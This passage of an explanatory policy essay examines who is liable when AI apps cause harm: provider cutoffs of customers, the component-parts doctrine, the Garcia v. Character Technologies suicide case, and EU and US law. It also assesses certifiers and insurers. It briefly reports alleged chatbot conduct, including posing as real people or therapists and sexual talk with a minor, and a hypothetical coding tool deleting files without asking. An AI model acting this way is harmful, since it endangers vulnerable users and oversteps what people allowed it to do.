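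Outsiders can't observe a provider's motives, but they could learn a good deal from how it makes decisions. A rule that the provider published before the dispute is more convincing than a reason it gives afterwards. OpenAI had partly done this, because its terms already restricted what customers could do with its models' outputs. But it published no rule about how past violations by other companies under the same owner would affect a customer like Cursor. It also hasn't published what SpaceX had to do to regain its trust, so another company in the same position wouldn't know what to do.

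The right amount of notice depends on the danger. A toy that tells children how to light matches should lose access at once, while a contract dispute can usually wait a few months. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days and then an extension, which suggests that it saw no immediate danger in the models Cursor already had. Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days, although it hadn't alleged any danger. Cursor had also negotiated a custom contract, which a one-person toy business is unlikely to get. European law offers little help, because the EU's cloud-switching rules protect customers who leave a provider but not those whose provider cuts them off, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

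Appeals are more useful if someone other than the provider decides them. Anthropic sued the Pentagon partly because the US Constitution requires the government to give a company a fair hearing before imposing certain penalties. A developer has no such right against private companies like Anthropic or OpenAI and must rely mainly on its contract. An independent arbitrator could review the provider's logs and the developer's safeguards in confidence, then publish a short decision. If the danger is urgent, the provider could suspend access first and let the developer appeal within days.

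Equal treatment would be the most informative test, but also the hardest to carry out. OpenAI doesn't refuse every competitor, since it has long supplied models to Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, which also competes with Codex. But Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. Because so few customers are the size of Cursor, outsiders have to compare written reasons case by case. For the thousands of smaller developers, providers could publish how often they suspended competitors and non-competitors after similar violations.

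A provider should also hold its own products to the rules it enforces on others. If OpenAI cut off a coding tool for deleting files without asking, an independent tester could check whether Codex does the same. If it did, OpenAI could still be right about the danger, but it would have to fix Codex or explain why only the competitor had to change.

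## Liability for harm done by an app, and insurers and auditors as certifiers

A provider might keep a dangerous customer because few people would trace any harm back to its model. Courts can make this less likely by letting injured people find out whose model an app used and sue the provider. But liability can also discourage a provider from checking apps, because companies are often held liable based on what they knew or controlled.

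### How liability can discourage checking

Suppose an app has a 3 percent chance each year of causing $20 million of harm. A review would cost the provider $100,000 and reduce the chance to 1 percent. These invented figures show how much the legal rule matters.

| When the provider must pay for harm | Expected cost without a review | Expected cost with a review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
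| Always | $600,000 | $300,000 | Review |
| Only if it was careless, and a review counts as care | $600,000 | $100,000 | Review |
| Only if it had examined the app | $0 | $300,000 | Don't review |

American law has elements of all three rules, though no court applies the last one so crudely. A provider's lawyers could therefore reasonably argue for or against looking at customers' apps.

### When the maker of a part is liable

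McArthur Davis lost half his thumb and three fingers at a microwave-oven factory in Memphis when a metal press restarted while he was clearing scrap from it. The press had a light curtain, a beam that stops the machinery when something interrupts it. The factory's layout placed a robot in the beam's path, so the line could run only with the curtain switched off. Davis sued Komatsu, which had made the press but not designed the layout.

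After a federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, the Tennessee Supreme Court confirmed in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) that the state follows the component-parts doctrine, which every other court that had considered it had adopted. Under this doctrine, a company that sells a sound part is generally not liable for a defect in somebody else's finished product. It can be liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the company substantially participated in fitting the part into the product's design and this made the product defective.

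The court reasoned that without the rule, a supplier would need an expert in every customer's business to second-guess the customer's designs. Giving technical advice does not by itself count as substantial participation, but helping to redesign the product to fit the part can.

There is also an argument for holding suppliers liable. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* (2025), a standard jury instruction, quotes a ruling that a supplier may be the only company an injured person can reach, and may be best placed to ensure safety.

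A general AI model is much like the press. If a toymaker instructs a model that isn't defective to discuss anything with toddlers, the doctrine would tend to protect the model's provider. If the toymaker's instructions are careful and the model still describes where to find knives, a lawyer could argue that the model itself is defective. A court would want to compare the model's behavior with and without the app, as Rodriguez and colleagues did for custom GPTs.

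However, Komatsu had no further role after selling its press, while an AI provider keeps running its model and can stop supplying it at any time. That makes it harder for a provider to argue that it had no practical way to intervene. Vetting apps could weaken its defence further. OpenAI told Latitude to build a filter for AI Dungeon, which is closer to helping design the product than testing a finished app against a published standard would be. A provider worried about this could set the standard and let the developer decide how to meet it.

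### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, after ten months of using Character.AI. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with the company's two founders and Google.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) sets out Garcia's allegations. Sewell became dependent on chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. Other chatbots presented themselves as therapists, and many insisted they were real people. The app did not check users' ages and had been rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. Sewell's own therapist did not know he was using it.

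Google had an unusual connection to Character Technologies. The company's founders had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety policies. They left in 2021 to start Character Technologies. Google later supplied the company with cloud computing and specialised chips, and in August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehire the founders. Garcia argued that Google had made a component of the app and had knowingly helped to distribute a defective product.

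In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of Garcia's claims continue. She allowed the claim against Google as a component supplier because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. She wrote that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public.

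The aiding and abetting claim required Google to have actually known about the wrongdoing it allegedly helped with. Carelessness or ignoring warning signs would not have been enough. Garcia could point to Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA, which Conway accepted as possible evidence of knowledge. A company lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to commission such research. The component claim creates the opposite incentive, because a company can be strictly liable for a defective part even if it didn't know about the defect.

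Conway also distinguished Google's services from those that Twitter offers everyone. Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies and sold them only to sophisticated customers. A negotiated contract with a large customer such as Cursor looks more like that arrangement. An ordinary API account looks more like Twitter's services, since PIRG's testers needed little more than an email address and a credit card to get access at most providers.

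### What the ruling established, and how the case ended

Conway was deciding a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She ruled that the law would allow the claims if Garcia could prove them. She did not find that the app was defective, that Google had supplied part of it, or that either had caused Sewell's death. Other courts may find her reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

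Garcia's lawyer called Google's possible liability as a component maker "historic." Google replied that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Both statements were compatible with the ruling, because nobody had yet tested the evidence.

The title of the law firm Morrison Foerster's note on the case, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, is somewhat broader than the decision. Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, such as the missing age check, and not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and notes that defendants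 have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately.

No appeals court or jury decided these questions. A filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies admitted no liability (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*). In February, lawyers were still arguing over their share of the pending settlement (Law360, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*).

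Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it owed more than $50 million and had a $20 million offer from Disney. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. On 4 November the court approved the rules for selling the business, the company said in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A family that sued now might recover little from the app's maker, so the family's lawyers have a strong reason to pursue a richer supplier.

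Even when a solvent company is found, it can be unclear how much of the harm it caused. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives an example in which one company supplies the data, another trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth offers it to users. It suggests borrowing from American law on polluted sites, where each contributor pays its share and has to prove any claim that it owes less. This would help victims, who rarely have access to the companies' systems.

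The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted by JURIST, opposes strict liability because courts see the harm an AI system does more easily than its benefits. No one sues when a chatbot talks a hundred people out of hurting themselves. His argument is a good reason to let companies show they took care, but it doesn't justify protecting a provider that never checked for risks.

### What European law requires

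The EU's AI Act defines a "provider" as whoever puts an AI system on the market under its own name, so a company that builds an app can be a provider too. Makers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since August 2025. They must give developers documentation on the model's abilities, limits and permitted uses, and on how to integrate it. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. None of these duties requires a model's maker to approve its customers' apps.

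A developer who modifies a model rarely takes on the model maker's duties. Williams and colleagues note that the AI Office expected very few to do so. The European Commission's guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Further training typically uses less than 1 percent of that power, so most developers stay far below the threshold.

Developers have more duties if their app counts as high-risk, as many tools for hiring, credit and education do. A company takes on a provider's duties if it sells someone else's high-risk system under its own name, substantially modifies such a system, or turns a general system into a high-risk one, for example by using a chatbot to screen job applicants. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the company assesses its own compliance, so even here the law usually requires no outside certifier.

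The EU has postponed these high-risk rules, and the Council gave final approval to the amendments in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The deadline for most listed uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, 2026), and the Act takes full effect only in 2028 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Parents who want somebody to test a tutoring app could also object to the delay, because they want the requirements sooner.

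The new Product Liability Directive may matter more to model providers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how it extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components. The directive counts software as a product even when it runs in the cloud, so a model that a toy queries over the internet could well be a component. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on sale after that date.

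Suppose a toy bear goes on sale in 2027, and a defect in its model injures a child. The family could sue the toymaker, the model provider or both, and would not have to prove that either was careless. The provider could defend itself by showing that the defect came from the toy's design or from the toymaker's instructions. The two companies could agree by contract which of them ultimately pays, but they could not take away the family's claim that way.

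The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. A sexual remark that upsets a child without causing such harm would not be grounds for a claim. Much of what PIRG heard from Kumma might therefore lead to no claim.

The directive also gives providers less reason to stay ignorant. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so. A provider that chose not to keep records might therefore find its model harder to defend. The Commission had planned a separate law to ease other claims over AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

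### American laws and the promise of safety

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, places duties on companies that offer companion chatbots to the public. They must have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and extra protections for users they know to be minors. People harmed by violations can sue. A provider that only supplies the model for such an app would usually have none of these duties.

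Under the other law, AB 316, companies that develop, modify or use AI can no longer defend themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A provider can still argue that the developer caused the harm, or that its model wasn't defective. Neither law requires a provider to inspect its customers' products. *Law at the Speed of AI* points to a further test, *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, which is about applying existing law to what a company's models and agents do.

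A provider that publicly called an app safe could also be sued over the assurance itself. In 1969 a California appeals court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes carrying the *Good Housekeeping* seal to sue the magazine's publisher. To win, she had to show that the publisher had been careless in vouching for the shoes.

Online stores have more protection from liability. In September 2026 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit accusing Google of falsely advertising its Play store as safe while it carried cryptocurrency scams. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* explains that the claims were barred by Section 230, which generally protects online services from liability for what others publish through them. The plaintiffs may amend their complaint, so the decision isn't final. A model provider might have a weaker case for the same protection, because its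 own model writes the app's answers.

### Two certificates for AI products

Developers can already buy AI certificates from organisations that don't supply their models. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. The AIUC-1 standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco start-up that launched in July 2025 to combine standards, audits and insurance for AI agents.

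| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company seeking the certificate | The company seeking the certificate |
| What the auditor examines | Policies, risk assessments, responsibilities and records | Safeguards and procedures, plus tests of the AI agent itself |
| Early holders | Anthropic, Amazon's cloud service | ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices |
| Evidence that it reduces harm | Little public evidence | Little public evidence |

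An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines how a company manages its AI systems. At a toymaker, the auditor might ask who decides whether a toy is ready for sale, how the company assesses risks to children and what it does after a complaint. These questions are useful, and a company that had never considered them might improve. But the auditor does not need to test the toy in a long conversation, so a well-organised company could hold the certificate and still sell a toy whose filters weaken during one.

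AIUC-1 is closer to product certification. It covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society. It also requires repeated technical tests, which suit products that change after approval. It was written mainly for businesses that buy AI agents, for instance to answer customers' calls. Testing whether such an agent leaks data or invents a refund policy is little help in deciding how a talking toy should treat a four-year-old.

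With both certificates, the applicant pays its own assessor, an arrangement that went wrong with credit ratings and Gujarat's pollution audits. Early holders also tend to be established companies with business customers to reassure, so a low rate of incidents among them would be weak evidence that the certificates work. It would be better to compare similar products before and after certification, or to have outsiders put the same questions to certified and uncertified products.

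### Why an insurer might be stricter

An insurer that certifies a bad product pays for the mistake. Suppose it covers an app for up to $5 million and believes a $20 million claim has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year. Its expected payout is $50,000 a year, so it charges $80,000. If the true chance is 3 percent, the expected payout is $150,000 and the insurer loses $70,000 a year on average. A rating agency that made the same error would keep its fee and risk only its reputation. American fire insurers had this incentive in the 1890s, when they paid for the electrical testing that grew into Underwriters Laboratories.

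The insurer's incentive to test apps rigorously is still weaker than it should be. A test that lowered the chance of harm from 3 to 1 percent would prevent $400,000 of expected harm a year but save the insurer only $100,000, because its policy covers a quarter of the loss. The insurer saves nothing when the test prevents harm that nobody would have sued over. And if the company that sets the test only arranges policies, while another insurer pays the claims, that company loses less from setting a lenient test.

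Insurers also need past claims to set prices, and AI has produced few. Settlements such as Garcia's are often confidential, and a developer may replace its model several times before a case ends. Some insurers would rather avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. With such an exclusion, a toymaker's ordinary liability insurance may not cover harm caused by what its toy says.

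### What a provider could contribute

An outside laboratory or insurer could test an app much better with the model provider's help. It needs access to the exact model version the app will use, both inside the app and on its own, permission to send thousands of test questions, and a warning before the provider replaces that version.

The provider's logs could show what happens after the test. A laboratory might learn from them that classifiers had flagged 40 of a toy's last 100,000 conversations, and that the rate had doubled since an update. It would not need to read most of the conversations, which matters for privacy after the leak of AI Dungeon players' stories. This monitoring would not work for customers whose contracts keep their content out of the logs, unless they agreed to share it themselves.

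Incident reports would be valuable because a laboratory that tests one toy can't tell whether other toys have the same fault. If a model began giving children dangerous answers in three toys, its provider could alert every laboratory that had certified a toy using that model. The provider could also stop providing the model to any toy that lost its certificate.

Certifying apps would give the provider more knowledge and control, and so perhaps more liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that AI companies certified by government-approved private bodies get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. It compares models to the telephone network, whose owner isn't liable when a fraudster makes a call. The comparison is imperfect because a model may write the fraudster's script. Broad protection would also remove much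 of the provider's reason to keep checking once it was certified.

A narrower rule would protect the sharing of test results and incident reports. Courts could refuse to treat either as proof of liability by itself, but still let people sue a provider that received a serious warning and did nothing. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* describes another way to discourage ignorance, in which courts presume that a system was defective if it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company proves otherwise. A provider that had tested the app and kept the results could then offer them as evidence.
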